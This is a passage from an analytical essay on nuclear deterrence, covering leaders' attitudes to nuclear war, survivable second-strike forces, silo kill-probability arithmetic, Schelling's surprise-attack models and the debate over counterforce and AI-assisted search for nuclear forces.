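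In *Castro Addresses Conference* (1992), Castro said that he had accepted the missiles mainly to strengthen the socialist bloc, and would have refused them if only Cuba's defence had been at stake. Those preferences are consistent, but they do not put national survival first. Arms Control Wonk (2009) lists Waltz's claim that nuclear weapons induce caution "especially in weak states", and Castro does not fit that claim well.

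Waltz could answer that the claim concerns states that own nuclear weapons, and Castro had none, since the missiles in Cuba were Soviet. Castro's letter was an appeal to Khrushchev, who weighed the consequences much as the theory expects. Khrushchev told Castro that the alarming cables had persuaded him there was no time for more consultation before settling. He had a motive for saying so, because he was answering complaints that he had not consulted Cuba.

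### Mao on surviving a nuclear war

On 18 November 1957 Mao Zedong told communist leaders in Moscow that a nuclear war might kill a third of the world's 2.7 billion people, or perhaps half. He said that imperialism would be finished, the survivors would all be socialist, and the population would recover within 50 or 100 years. Mao (1957), in *Excerpt from the Unedited Translation of Mao Zedong’s Speech*, also called the prospect "very scary". He was discussing a war that the West might force on the communist countries, and he wanted 15 years of peace to build up industry.

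China had no atomic bomb at the time, and a leader in that position can discourage nuclear threats by appearing unafraid of nuclear war. Mao had good reason to understate D whatever he privately felt, so the speech is weak evidence about how he would have acted.

By January 1965 China had tested a bomb, and Mao spoke less dramatically, though he did not disown his earlier remarks about survivors. He told the American journalist Edgar Snow that calling the bomb a "paper tiger" had been a figure of speech and that nuclear war was certainly not a good thing. Snow's *Interview with Mao* also reports him saying that China wanted only a few bombs, since probably no country would dare to use them.

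China was mostly cautious after that. It promised never to use nuclear weapons first and kept its arsenal small. The one large exception came in March 1969, when Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on a disputed river island, even though the Soviet Union had far more nuclear weapons. Moscow hinted at nuclear strikes, and that autumn Beijing agreed to border talks. A leader who didn't care about losing half his people would have had little reason to agree, though Mao had been willing to take risks short of nuclear war.

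### Why it can help to seem mad

A mad leader might carry out a suicidal threat that a sane one may shrink from, so apparent madness in the threatener raises w and makes the threat stronger. The threat is weaker if the target is really indifferent to loss, because that lowers D towards zero.

Pretending to be mad can also harm the leader making the threat, because a leader who seems capable of anything may seem capable of attacking without provocation, which raises f. In the running example, raising w from 0.02 to 0.5 lifts the expected penalty for attacking from 7.8 to 435.5. If the pretence also raises f from 0.01 to 0.44, the penalty is only 5.5, lower than it was before the pretence. The pretence is therefore useful only if the madness seems to depend on what the other side does.

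President Richard Nixon hoped to use this effect to end the Vietnam War. Burr and Kimball (2015) write that he wanted the other side to think he "might be crazy". From 13 to 30 October 1969, American forces, including bombers and missile submarines, were on a secret nuclear alert. American ships also shadowed Soviet merchant vessels bound for the North Vietnamese port of Haiphong (History News Network). In *The Madman Nuclear Alert* (2003), Sagan and Suri interpret the operation as a test of Nixon's "madman theory", meant to signal to Moscow and Hanoi that he would do whatever was necessary to end the war.

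Nixon may instead have meant the 1969 nuclear alert to discourage a Soviet attack on China, which Soviet leaders were considering during the border dispute. State Department historians with full access to the classified record could not find a definitive explanation, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery*.

On either account, the alert had little visible effect. The CIA reported on 27 October that it saw no sign of acute Soviet concern. The Los Angeles Times' *Nixon Ordered Secret Nuclear Alert Amid Vietnam War* suggests that Moscow may not have cared, may have had less influence over Hanoi than Nixon believed, or may not have noticed. According to the History News Network, the Soviets noticed the alert but weren't "jarred" by it. Because the alert was secret and its purpose is uncertain, it is a poor test of whether feigned madness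 works.

The alert is better evidence about a president's control of his forces. *The Madman Nuclear Alert* documents how American commanders resisted some of Nixon's orders, ignored others and carried out others more vigorously than he had asked, in ways that suited their own organisations. Nixon had not told them what the alert was for. General Earle Wheeler, the country's most senior military officer, wrote afterwards that its success was difficult to measure because "the objectives of the test are unknown".

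## Nuclear forces that could survive a first strike

A leader who is willing to retaliate, and whose officers will obey, still needs weapons that work after an enemy attack. In the late 1950s many well-informed people took it for granted that the weapons would survive, reasoning that attacking would be suicide once both sides had hydrogen bombs. Winston Churchill, the American diplomat George Kennan and the leaders of both American parties held some version of this view.

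Wohlstetter argued in 1958 that deterrence "is not automatic", because a first strike might destroy nearly all of a country's nuclear force. He was replying to the journalist Richard Rovere, who had written that if the Russians had 10,000 nuclear missiles and the United States had ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, only "an insane adventurer" would attack. Rovere assumed that all ten bombs would reach their targets. Wohlstetter estimated that each bomber would have only about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving, even if the ten were kept at separate places in shelters that could withstand anything short of being inside the bomb crater. With 1,000 missiles aimed at each bomber, those odds require each missile to have only a 1.4 percent chance of hitting.

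The argument grew out of a question the Air Force asked RAND in 1951 about how to base its bombers overseas, as *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski, 2009) recounts. In a crisis, the Air Force planned to move its bombers from about 30 bases in the United States to about 70 installations abroad. But the Soviet Union could drop 50 to 100 times as much explosive power on bases near its territory as on distant ones. Wohlstetter's team recommended operating mainly from the United States, which was also much cheaper. The Air Force brought many bombers home and kept the foreign bases mainly for refuelling.

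### Six hurdles

Wohlstetter listed six hurdles that a retaliatory force has to clear:

1. Running in peacetime. The force must be affordable and reasonably safe for years on end. A squadron of heavy bombers cost perhaps $500 million over five years, and a single $16 million missile might destroy it on the ground. Even after allowing for missiles that failed or missed, the attacker had a cost advantage of about ten to one, so simply buying more bases was a losing game. Driving missiles around on trucks or keeping more armed bombers in the air would make accidents more likely.
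2. Surviving the attack. Bombers that were ready to take off quickly could escape an attack by other bombers. They had a poorer chance against intercontinental missiles, and a worse one against missiles from submarines near the coast.
3. Deciding to retaliate and sending the order. An enemy might jam long-distance radio or destroy the communication centres. Submarines and airborne bombers were especially exposed to this problem.
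4. Reaching enemy territory. Most American bombers of the early 1960s would have only medium range, so they would need tanker aircraft or a stop abroad.
5. Getting past the defences. Minuteman, a land-based missile, and Polaris, a submarine missile, were small enough to disperse or hide, but this left less room for decoys and jammers.
6. Destroying the target. Wohlstetter imagined a city of 900,000 people spread over 40 square miles. Five half-megaton weapons with an average miss of two miles would kill about half of them if they had no shelters. If the shelters could withstand 100 pounds per square inch, the attacker would need about 60 weapons, and against deep rock shelters it might need more than 1,000.

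A force must clear every hurdle, so a weakness at one can make it ineffective even if it does well at the others. If a weapon has an 80 percent chance of clearing each of the last five hurdles, about 33 weapons in 100 will reach and destroy their targets. If the chance of receiving the order falls to 5 percent and the other chances stay the same, only about 2 in 100 will.

Retaliating after a first strike became easier in some ways. Long-range missiles carried enough fuel to reach their targets and flew over the defences against bombers, and neither the United States nor the Soviet Union built strong shelters for most of its city dwellers. It was still difficult to protect the forces from a first strike and to command them afterwards.

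### The arithmetic of destroying a silo

A silo is an underground concrete shaft that shields a missile from blast. Bunn and Tsipis (1983), in *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack*, report that Minuteman silos could withstand up to about 2,000 pounds per square inch. A half-megaton warhead therefore had to explode within about 300 metres, its lethal radius against that silo. The usual measure of accuracy is the circular error probable, or CEP, which is the radius within which half the warheads land. The standard formula combines the two:

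kill probability = 1 − 0.5^((lethal radius / CEP)²)

When the lethal radius equals the CEP, half the warheads land close enough to destroy the target, so the kill probability is 0.5. When it is twice the CEP, the probability is about 0.94. *Notes on Firing Theory* (Washburn, 2002) derives the formula for these probabilities from two simplifying assumptions: warheads scatter around the target in a normal distribution, equally in all directions, and each one destroys everything inside its lethal radius and nothing outside it.

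Accuracy matters more than explosive power because the lethal radius grows only with the cube root of the yield. Halving the CEP quadruples the exponent in the formula. An attacker would need bombs eight times as powerful to get the same effect without improving accuracy.

Suppose an attacker fires two warheads at each of 1,000 silos, 80 percent of the warheads work, and a working warhead destroys a silo if it lands within 300 metres. With a CEP of 300 metres, half of the working warheads land within that distance, so each warhead fired has a 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 chance of destroying its silo. A silo survives both warheads with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so about 360 silos remain. With a CEP of 100 metres, about 41 remain.

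| CEP | Chance that a working warhead destroys its silo | Silos left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 6% | 906 |
| 500 m | 22% | 678 |
| 300 m | 50% | 360 |
| 200 m | 79% | 136 |
| 100 m | 99.8% | 41 |

Better accuracy would then gain almost nothing, since both warheads fail to work at 40 of the 1,000 silos.

Bunn and Tsipis used a CEP of 250 metres for the best Soviet missiles of 1983, meaning that half the warheads would land within that distance of the target, and a reliability of 75 percent. With these figures, two warheads aimed at a silo would destroy it 72 percent of the time, so an attack on all 1,000 Minuteman silos would leave about 280 missiles. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff had a similar estimate.

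All these figures assume that warheads fail independently of one another. Planners could get closer to this by sending the two warheads on different missiles. If both were on the same missile and failed only when that missile failed, 200 silos would survive in the 100-metre case instead of 41.

Shared aiming errors are harder to avoid. A mistake in mapping a missile field, or a strong wind above it, sends many warheads off target in the same direction. Bunn and Tsipis calculated that a shared error of less than 100 metres would hardly matter, but they thought an attacker could not rule out a larger one. If every warhead in the 100-metre case was off by the same 300 metres, roughly 400 silos would survive. The first explosion at a silo might also destroy the second incoming warhead, an effect known as fratricide. Bunn and Tsipis concluded that Soviet leaders could not be reasonably confident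 of destroying much more than half of the American land-based missiles.

Wohlstetter had warned that American uncertainty about the accuracy of Soviet missiles would not deter Soviet planners, who knew more about their own missiles and could choose when to attack. Bunn and Tsipis wrote about doubts that the Soviet planners themselves would have. No country could rehearse an attack with 2,000 warheads, and a new American missile typically had only 25 to 30 flight tests as it entered service. Such doubts should restrain a government that can live with peace, but they are a weaker restraint on one that expects to be attacked within hours.

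### Silos, bombers and submarines

Land-based missiles made up only about a quarter of US strategic forces in 1983. Bombers and submarines made up the rest, and each overcame Wohlstetter's hurdles in a different way.

Silos could protect missiles even without warning. They forced an attacker to aim at each missile separately, and buried cables connected them to their launch crews. But they could not move, so they became less safe as enemy missiles became more accurate.

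Bombers made the decision to retaliate easier because they could take off on a doubtful warning and still come back. Wilson traces the "fail-safe" procedure to a report that Wohlstetter's group issued in 1956. Crews would fly to a set point and then turn back unless they received a specific order to go on. A crew whose radio failed during a false alarm would therefore go home, whereas under a rule to continue unless recalled, one broken radio could have started a war. But bombers needed warning to take off before an attack. Wohlstetter found that they averaged 31 hours of flying a month in 1956, or about 4 percent of the time, although many people believed that a third of them were always in the air.

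Submarines survived by hiding, since an attacker can't apply the kill formula without knowing where to aim. In the early 1980s, submarine-launched missiles were also too inaccurate to destroy silos, partly because any error in the submarine's estimated position or speed carried over to the missile. Submarines could therefore devastate cities in retaliation but do little to disarm an enemy in a first strike.

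An attacker would have had to defeat the bombers, land-based missiles and submarines at almost the same moment. A breakthrough against one, such as a way to track submarines, would have left the other two intact.

### Command and communication

All three forces needed an order to retaliate. Seawater blocks most radio waves, so a submerged submarine can receive only slow, very-low-frequency signals from a few large transmitters on land or from aircraft trailing long wires. Silo crews and bomber crews were easier to reach, but they too depended on a small number of leaders and headquarters. An attacker that could not destroy 1,000 silos might still hope to destroy the leaders and headquarters, and the defender could not prevent this by buying more missiles.

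From 1961 to 1990, the Strategic Air Command kept a general in the air at all times, in an aircraft that could take over command if a strike destroyed its headquarters. A government could also let officers fire on their own authority, make retaliation automatic, or launch its missiles on warning, before the enemy's warheads arrived, but these remedies created new dangers.

In *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas Bases* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1960), Wohlstetter explained why he would not count on launching missiles on radar warning. Radar would detect missiles from Soviet territory only 13 to 16 minutes before they hit the United States, and missiles from submarines could reach bases deep inside the country in about ten minutes. In that time, someone would have to interpret the signals, reach the president and get an irreversible decision, since missiles, unlike bombers, cannot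 be recalled. General Thomas Power, the head of the Strategic Air Command, told Congress that he could not foresee launching missiles on radar detection alone, so their sites had to be hardened.

In 1960, the strategist Herman Kahn discussed a question that asked people to choose between a nuclear force that no attack could destroy but that carried a 1 percent risk of accidental war, and one that was safe from accidents but vulnerable to a clever attack. Most chose the force that was safe from accidents, according to John Wohlstetter's *Herman Kahn* (2010).

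### When each side had a secure force

The United States was the first country to deploy nuclear forces that could survive a first strike. The submarine *George Washington* began the first Polaris missile patrol in November 1960, and the first Minuteman missiles went on alert in October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. By the mid-1960s the United States had hundreds of each missile.

The date when Soviet forces could survive a first strike is harder to establish. In 1962 the Soviet Union had only a few dozen intercontinental missiles, most of them unprotected and slow to prepare for launch. It began deploying large numbers of missiles in silos in about 1966, and submarines comparable to the Polaris boats in 1967. Milne's archival study nevertheless dates a durable balance to the early or mid-1960s, while the Pentagon's official history describes both sides as able to absorb a first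 strike by 1972.

In 1962 an American president could not be sure that a first strike would destroy every Soviet bomber and missile, and even a few that survived might have destroyed American cities. But a Soviet leader could not be sure that many would survive. Wohlstetter had feared that the United States would be the vulnerable side in the early 1960s, but his analysis turned out to fit the Soviet Union better.

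### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Vulnerable forces are dangerous even if neither government wants a war. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two rational opponents could frighten each other into war. His example was a homeowner who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, perhaps in self-defence.

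The full text is a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*. In the later edition, Schelling (1980) gives each side a value of 1 for peace, 0.5 for a successful surprise attack, 0 if both attack, and −0.5 for being caught by surprise. Both therefore like peace best. Each also knows that there is some probability P that the other will attack anyway, through error or irrationality. The choice then looks like this:

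- Waiting is worth (1 − P) × 1 − P × 0.5.
- Attacking is worth (1 − P) × 0.5.

Waiting is better than attacking as long as P, the probability that the other side attacks, is below 0.5. If P is 0.2, waiting is worth 0.7 and attacking 0.4. If P is 0.8, waiting is worth −0.2 and attacking 0.1, so each side attacks in self-defence and both end up with 0.

In this model, the two fears do not increase each other, as Schelling had expected them to. If both sides know P, worrying about the other's worries adds nothing, and the risk of war either stays the same or jumps to certainty.

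He got the spiral from a second model, in which each side relies on an imperfect warning system. A more sensitive system is less likely to miss a bomber but more likely to mistake a seagull for one. A government that feels more threatened makes its system more sensitive, which raises the chance that it will "retaliate" against an attack that never happened. Its opponent sees the greater danger and does the same. Wilson recounts that in April 1958 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, described how this might end. Two bomber fleets, each sent up because of a false alarm, would sight each other over the Arctic and conclude that the attack was real.

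Whether the spiral dies out depends on how strongly each side reacts. Suppose that whenever one side's chance of attacking by mistake rises by one percentage point, the other side's rises by k points. Schelling's condition for stability is that the product of the two reactions, here k², is less than 1. If it is, an initial rise of one point on one side grows to 1/(1 − k²) points, which is 1.3 points if k is 0.5 and 5.3 if k is 0.9. If k is 1 or more, the rise has no limit short of war.

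Survivable forces help in both models. In the warning model, a government whose weapons can survive an attack has less reason to act on a doubtful signal, so k is smaller. In the other model, survivable forces make a surprise attack less likely to succeed. Let h be the value of a successful surprise attack, −h the value of suffering one, and Q the chance that a surprise attack succeeds. When these are the same for both sides, waiting is better as long as the fear of attack, P, is below 1 − Qh. If h is 0.9 and a surprise attack is certain to succeed, a 10 percent fear of attack is enough to make each side strike. If a surprise attack succeeds only one time in ten, the fear would have to reach 91 percent.

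Wilson points out that the secure second strike does not appear in Schelling's original argument. Schelling made the connection later in 1958, after he arrived at RAND, and Wohlstetter and others used the new word "stability" to support basing plans they already favoured. The inference from a secure second strike to stability is still sound, because a lower Q raises the threshold in the model. But Wilson's history is a good reason to check each plan separately. A bomber on alert cannot simply wait the way a missile in a silo or submarine can.

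A country can therefore benefit when its enemy's weapons become safer from attack. Schelling compared the two sides to distrustful partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one partner cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy him one. Schelling accepted that the U.S. Navy had to look for better ways to detect submarines, but thought Americans should perhaps also hope it would fail, because Soviet leaders would have less reason to fire first if their missile submarines were safe.

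He also argued that more missiles could make both sides safer. Suppose a country needs 100 missiles left for retaliation and each attacking missile has a 50 percent chance of destroying one. If the country has 200 missiles, the attacker needs just over 200 to leave it with fewer than 100. The attacker needs more than 800 if the country has 400, and more than 2,400 if it has 800. The larger the two forces, the harder it is for either side to build or hide enough extra missiles to disarm the other.

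That calculation is for missiles with one warhead each. By the time Bunn and Tsipis wrote, one version of the Soviet SS-18 carried ten, each able to strike a different target. About 240 such missiles could carry the 2,400 warheads needed against 800 silos, so an attacker could destroy far more missiles than it used.

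## Whether secure arsenals ended the contest for advantage

By 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union could each absorb a first strike and still devastate the other, yet both went on building weapons that threatened the other's missiles. This posed a problem for the nuclear revolution thesis, the claim that secure retaliatory forces make victory impossible and so should end most military competition between nuclear powers.

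The thesis that secure arsenals ended the contest for advantage builds on the work of Bernard Brodie, one of the first civilian nuclear strategists, who wrote in 1946 that the main purpose of armed forces must change from winning wars to preventing them. Robert Jervis developed the thesis most fully in the 1980s. He argued that being ahead no longer protects a country, because an enemy with a secure arsenal can destroy it even if it is winning. Waltz added that once a country has enough weapons to retaliate, more of them are worth very little. Charles Glaser, who has defended the thesis more recently, stressed that a country that threatens its rival's deterrent may make that rival more frightened and better armed.

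If they are right, three things should follow:

- Countries stop adding weapons once they can be sure of retaliating.
- Governments care little about which side has more.
- Nuclear rivals avoid major war with each other.

The superpowers did avoid war, for whatever reasons. They did not stop racing or counting.

### Racing past sufficiency

In the early 1980s the Reagan administration proposed adding 10,000 accurate counterforce warheads to American missiles, as von Hippel (2017) recalls in *Comments on "The New Era of Nuclear Arsenal Vulnerability"*. The U.S. Navy planned to hunt Soviet nuclear-missile submarines. Ford and Rosenberg (2005), in *The Naval Intelligence Underpinnings of Reagan's Maritime Strategy*, describe this as a way to pressure Moscow in a crisis or early in a war. Jervis's reasoning implies that those submarines were about the worst possible target, because they gave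 Soviet leaders a reason to wait.

American intelligence thought the Soviet Union was preparing to "fight, survive, and win" a nuclear war. Moscow denied seeking a counterforce capability or military advantage, according to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*.

Jervis thought much of this behaviour was a mistake by officials who still reasoned in pre-nuclear terms. That may be true, but it turns a prediction about what governments will do into advice about what they should do, which the record of the arms race cannot refute.

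Brendan Green's *The Revolution That Failed* (2020) is a history of the American side of the arms race. Craig and Amadae (2021), in *The myth of the nuclear revolution*, credit Green with showing that the United States abandoned mutual assured destruction as a policy in the late Cold War and sought superiority. Green traces Carter's move towards the countervailing strategy to a new American reading of Soviet doctrine and civil defence, so the policy changed because officials saw the Soviet Union differently, not because of a new Soviet weapon.

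American officials also had secret reasons to think that competition might give the United States an advantage. Long and Green (2015), in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, found that the country had learned to track Soviet missile submarines and mobile land-based missiles much better than most analysts believed. At times it trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. Press (2023), in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, describes how the Americans studied Soviet patrol areas, routes and radio habits in peacetime, placed sensors where submarines had to pass, and then practised following them. The best-known sensors were the underwater listening posts of the Sound Surveillance System, which made the oceans relatively transparent, but only for the United States (Defense One, 2020).

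Soviet leaders often did not know how exposed their submarines were. Press calls submarines "fail-deadly" because a country's safest weapons can become its most vulnerable without any sign of the change.

The tracking weakens the idea that the officials who kept competing were simply confused. But it did not give the United States a way to disarm the Soviet Union, which still had well over 1,000 missiles in silos.

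### Three reasons to keep competing

The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press offered a broader explanation in their book *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020). They accept that nuclear weapons are the best tools of deterrence ever made, and give three reasons why rivals compete anyway:

- Stalemate is hard to reach. The Soviet Union had the bomb from 1949, but American planners went on preparing an overwhelming pre-emptive strike through the 1950s. Lieber and Press date mutual assured destruction only from 1965.
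- Stalemate may not last. A government that is secure today has to worry about its rival's next submarine detector or guidance system, and may hope to build one first.
- Conventional war is still possible. A country that is losing one may threaten to use a few nuclear weapons, so both sides want limited options and strong forces behind them.

The first reason depends on how sure retaliation has to be to deter an attack. Press places Waltz and Bundy among the optimists, who think even a vulnerable arsenal deters because a small chance of catastrophe is enough. Pessimists answer that deterrence also has to work against a desperate enemy in the middle of a war. Almost every nuclear state has followed the pessimists in designing its own forces. China was the main exception for decades but no longer is.

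The inequality suggests why both views are plausible. In the running example, cutting s, the chance that retaliation gets through, from 0.9 to 0.1 still leaves an expected penalty of 39.5, well above the gain of 10, as the optimists would expect. But a state with exposed forces is also tempted to strike early, and with s that low, a small rise in f is enough to undo deterrence. A counterforce programme may well change both s and f at once.

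### Hardening against accuracy

In a 2017 article, "The New Era of Counterforce", Lieber and Press made the technical case that stalemate can end. They summarised it for physicists in *The New Era of Nuclear Arsenal Vulnerability*. Countries protect their weapons mainly by hardening them, as with silos, or by concealing them, as with submarines and mobile launchers. Having many weapons also helps, but arsenals have shrunk since the Cold War. Lieber and Press argue that weapons are now accurate enough to destroy hardened targets and that better sensors are making concealed ones easier to find.

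They used the standard kill-probability formula to compare American warheads of 1985 with modern ones. The first column of the table gives their estimates for one warhead against a hardened silo. The other columns assume two warheads per silo, each failing independently of the other.

| Warhead | One warhead destroys the silo | Two warheads do | Silos left out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine missile, 1985 | 9% | 17% | 166 |
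| Land-based missile, 1985 | 54% | 79% | 42 |
| Land-based missile, modern | 75% | 94% | 12 or 13 |
| Submarine missile, modern | 80% | 96% | 8 |

Submarine missiles have improved the most and are now at least as good as land-based missiles at destroying silos. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a Belfer Center policy brief on the article, puts their current success rate at about 90 percent, which would leave two silos intact.

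Lieber and Press conclude that a modern strike could destroy all 200 targets. By simple multiplication, a few missiles would survive, enough to destroy several cities, so their conclusion appears to depend on other improvements they describe.

Greater accuracy lets an attacker largely avoid fratricide between warheads. Warheads aimed at the same silo must arrive at least three to five seconds apart, or the first explosion may wreck the second warhead. But six to eight seconds after an explosion near the ground, a dust cloud forms that can destroy anything flying through it. Attackers therefore once had time for only two warheads per silo. The cloud matters only if a warhead explodes near the silo without destroying it, which accurate warheads rarely do. They either hit or malfunction, and most that malfunction never reach the area, so an attacker can send a third warhead. If each warhead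 has an 80 percent chance of destroying its silo, sending three per silo would leave one or two of 200 silos intact.

Another improvement is rapid retargeting, which lets headquarters assign a target to a spare missile within minutes if the first missile visibly fails after launch. Many American submarine warheads also have a fuse that measures whether the warhead will land long or short and changes the height of the explosion to compensate. Lieber and Press estimate that this fuse alone more than doubles the submarine fleet's ability to destroy hardened targets.

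Accuracy also makes smaller weapons useful. Press calculates that the average miss distance of American missiles has roughly halved twice since 1985, so a warhead with 1/64 of the explosive power could be as effective against a silo. Some attacks could use conventional weapons, or nuclear explosions high enough to create little fallout. A president might find such a strike easier to order.

All of this comes from a targeting model. Lieber and Press acknowledge that it leaves out the attacker's skill, errors in intelligence and the chance that the victim launches its missiles before the warheads arrive.

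### Concealment against sensors

The evidence that nuclear weapons have become harder to hide is less exact. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. Since then, drones and ground sensors have supplemented satellites, and radar can detect targets through cloud and darkness. The first American spy satellites could pick out objects about 25 feet across, while commercial satellites can now pick out objects one foot across. Early satellites dropped their film to Earth in canisters, so analysts might wait weeks for images that now arrive almost at once.

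Lieber and Press tested the effect on a map of North Korea. They found that existing American satellites could image the roads around its missile bases at least every 90 minutes, and that drones could watch the whole road network continuously. A launcher moving at 40 kilometres an hour could travel 60 kilometres in 90 minutes, so the result depends heavily on the drones, some of which would have to fly inside North Korean airspace.

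Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, finds the general trend convincing but notes that the North Korean result does not carry over directly to countries as large as Russia or China. He points out that stronger powers have several times considered disarming small nuclear states but have never done it, even when the small arsenals were probably vulnerable. Conventional retaliation, allies, norms and geography helped hold them back.

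### The objections

*New Era or New Error?* (Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas, 2019) concentrated on American missile submarines. Lieber and Press had cited American success against Soviet submarines and assumed that better sensors would bring more of it. Snyder and Pelopidas objected that this assumption presupposes the answer and ignores physical limits. Lieber and Press had not estimated the greatest distance at which an enemy can detect an American submarine, which is the number that matters. A pursuer that can hear a submarine only from close by has to find it first in a very large ocean and then follow it unnoticed.

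Other critics had raised similar points in letters in 2018. The physicist Alvin Saperstein wrote that nothing described in the argument threatened missiles deep under the ocean. Rachel Carr and Thomas MacDonald accepted the figures for silos but thought they mattered little, because only the United States and Russia then kept a large share of their weapons in them. (China has since built large silo fields.) They also complained that the discussion of sensors listed advances by the "seekers" but did not give a comparable account of what the "hiders" might do.

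Lieber and Press replied that people had also called Soviet submarines secure when the United States was trailing all of them. New American submarines will have to evade whatever sensors appear over the next 30 to 40 years. They added that many states without silos keep aircraft, mobile missiles and command posts in hardened shelters, which accurate weapons can also destroy. They agreed that countermeasures work, and concluded from this that rich countries will protect their forces more easily than poor ones.

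The reply is persuasive about Russia, China and smaller powers facing the United States, but it does not answer Snyder and Pelopidas, who asked about American submarines. Soviet submarines were noisy and their pursuers were quiet, and no country has that advantage over the United States today.

Craig and Amadae instead accepted, for the sake of argument, that the United States might soon be able to win a nuclear war. They argued that the arms race could have lasted for decades without being rational, just as the United States refused to recognise communist China for 30 years before giving up that policy. They also argued that military planners prepared to win a nuclear war throughout the Cold War, but presidents made concessions when war seemed near over Berlin and Cuba, despite having far more weapons than the Soviet Union.

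Lieber and Press write, as if making a forecast, that the United States "will continue" to develop ways to counter China's retaliatory forces. Craig and Amadae also object that this is a policy choice that Lieber and Press have long recommended. Green's evidence about Carter supports the objection, since no new Soviet weapon forced his decision. But a government that had a choice did not necessarily choose wrongly, and the tracking of Soviet submarines suggests that some of the competition produced real advantages.

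### What AI adds to the search

Press expects AI to help the side searching for nuclear forces, because finding a submarine or a launcher means picking a faint pattern out of noise. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, agrees in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) that algorithms could combine data from many drones and satellites fast enough to follow launchers almost in real time. But he doubts that this would be enough for a disarming strike.

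An attacker who finds a mobile launcher must still pass on its location, order the attack and wait for the weapon to arrive. During the half-hour flight of an intercontinental missile, a launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour can move 20 kilometres. A missile from a nearby submarine might take ten minutes, in which time the launcher could move about seven kilometres. AI can shorten the analysis but not the flight time. Armed drones close to the launcher could reduce the delay further if they survived the air defences. The attacker would have to do all this for every launcher at about the same time, while the owner was moving them and setting out decoys.

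Submarines are harder still to find. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, explains that a sensor searching the ocean decides thousands or millions of times an hour whether a sound is a target or noise. If it makes a million decisions an hour and wrongly reports a submarine in one of every 100,000, it produces 240 false alarms a day, in an area that may contain one submarine or none. A less sensitive detector raises fewer false alarms but misses more real submarines. A better algorithm reduces this trade-off but doesn't remove it. One that cut false alarms by 90% without missing more submarines would still produce 24 a day.

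The submarine also moves, perhaps into water the searcher has just checked. In the simplest model of random search, the chance of finding it is 1 − e^(−n), where n is the search effort measured in complete sweeps of the area. Effort equal to one sweep gives a 63 percent chance, and three sweeps give 95 percent. Even at 95 percent each, the chance of finding all of ten submarines is only about 60 percent, and the searcher must then track every one until the attack. These odds give much less protection to a country with a single submarine on patrol.

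Stefanick expects the missile submarines of the United States, Russia and China to remain reliable retaliatory forces for at least 20 years. New sensors and underwater drones are easier to install and maintain near home than off a distant enemy's coast, so Russia and China can use them to protect the waters where their submarines patrol. The greatest threat to those submarines is the American attack submarine fleet, which shrank from 96 boats in 1985 to 50 in 2022. Climate change may also make submarines harder to find. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) modelled sound in the North Atlantic and western Pacific and found that warming shortens detection ranges in most areas.

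These forecasts could turn out to be wrong. Horowitz says the risks would grow if AI and related technologies advanced faster than most experts assumed. Respondents to a 2017 survey he cites put AI that can do mathematical research about 45 years away, and AI systems were already doing it by 2026. But an underwater drone also needs power, quiet engines and a way to send messages through seawater, and better software helps with these only by speeding up the engineering.

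### Confidence and risk

Sensors can be destabilizing even if they would fail in a war, because a government that suspects its submarines are exposed may act on that suspicion. Press notes that even people who doubt AI's value for finding nuclear forces concede that it will make the owners of those forces less confident.

Horowitz builds his main prediction on this. The more confident a state is that it could retaliate, the less likely it is to use AI in dangerous ways, such as automating its warning system or removing people from launch decisions. A state that fears losing its weapons in the first minutes may accept an unreliable system because it is fast. He suggests that North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, would be more tempted to do this than the United States.

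The danger also depends on how well users understand the technology. Horowitz expects people to trust a new system too much at first, then too little after it disappoints them, and only later about the right amount. The danger is greatest when a nervous government is in the first stage. In experiments Horowitz cites, people with a reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people with no aid. Those with the aid missed events it failed to flag and followed its advice when other instruments showed it was wrong.

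Horowitz acknowledges that there is little evidence, since armed forces have barely begun to put modern AI into nuclear systems. Russia is a difficult case because it has one of the two largest arsenals, yet has shown more interest than the United States in uncrewed nuclear weapons, such as the Poseidon torpedo. Horowitz attributes this to Russia's conventional weakness, which makes it rely more on nuclear forces. That explanation is plausible, but it means that a large arsenal does not guarantee caution.

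If he is right, a country that gets better at finding its rival's weapons may also make the rival's warning system more prone to error. The country lowers s for its rival and raises f for itself.

### What both camps can accept

Glaser and Press disagree more about how much counterforce the United States should want than about what it can achieve. In *Counterforce Revisited* (2005), Fetter and Glaser judged counterforce useless against the Soviet arsenal, and Lieber and Press agree that a disarming strike was out of reach from the mid-1960s until the end of the Cold War. Fetter and Glaser allow that planning to limit damage might be worth its dangers against a small arsenal, in a narrow set of circumstances. Small arsenals are also where Lieber and Press see the greatest change.

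Neither camp thinks silos alone are enough against a very accurate attacker. Carr and MacDonald pointed to the mix of submarines, mobile launchers and bombers as the remedy, and Press recommends much the same. He thinks a country can still build a survivable force without launching on warning or greatly enlarging its arsenal, if it has both hardened and mobile weapons and does not rely entirely on submarines. A rich country can do this more easily than North Korea can.

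Both can also accept that counterforce feeds arms races. Von Hippel notes that a few warheads would do grave damage to a large country, while attacking its missiles, airfields and command posts takes a great many. Lieber and Press similarly warned in the Atlantic Council's *US Strategy and Force Posture for an Era of Nuclear Tripolarity* (2023) that if the United States targets only military sites, it will need a large arsenal and will probably end up in a three-way arms race with Russia and China.

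## Making a suicidal threat believable

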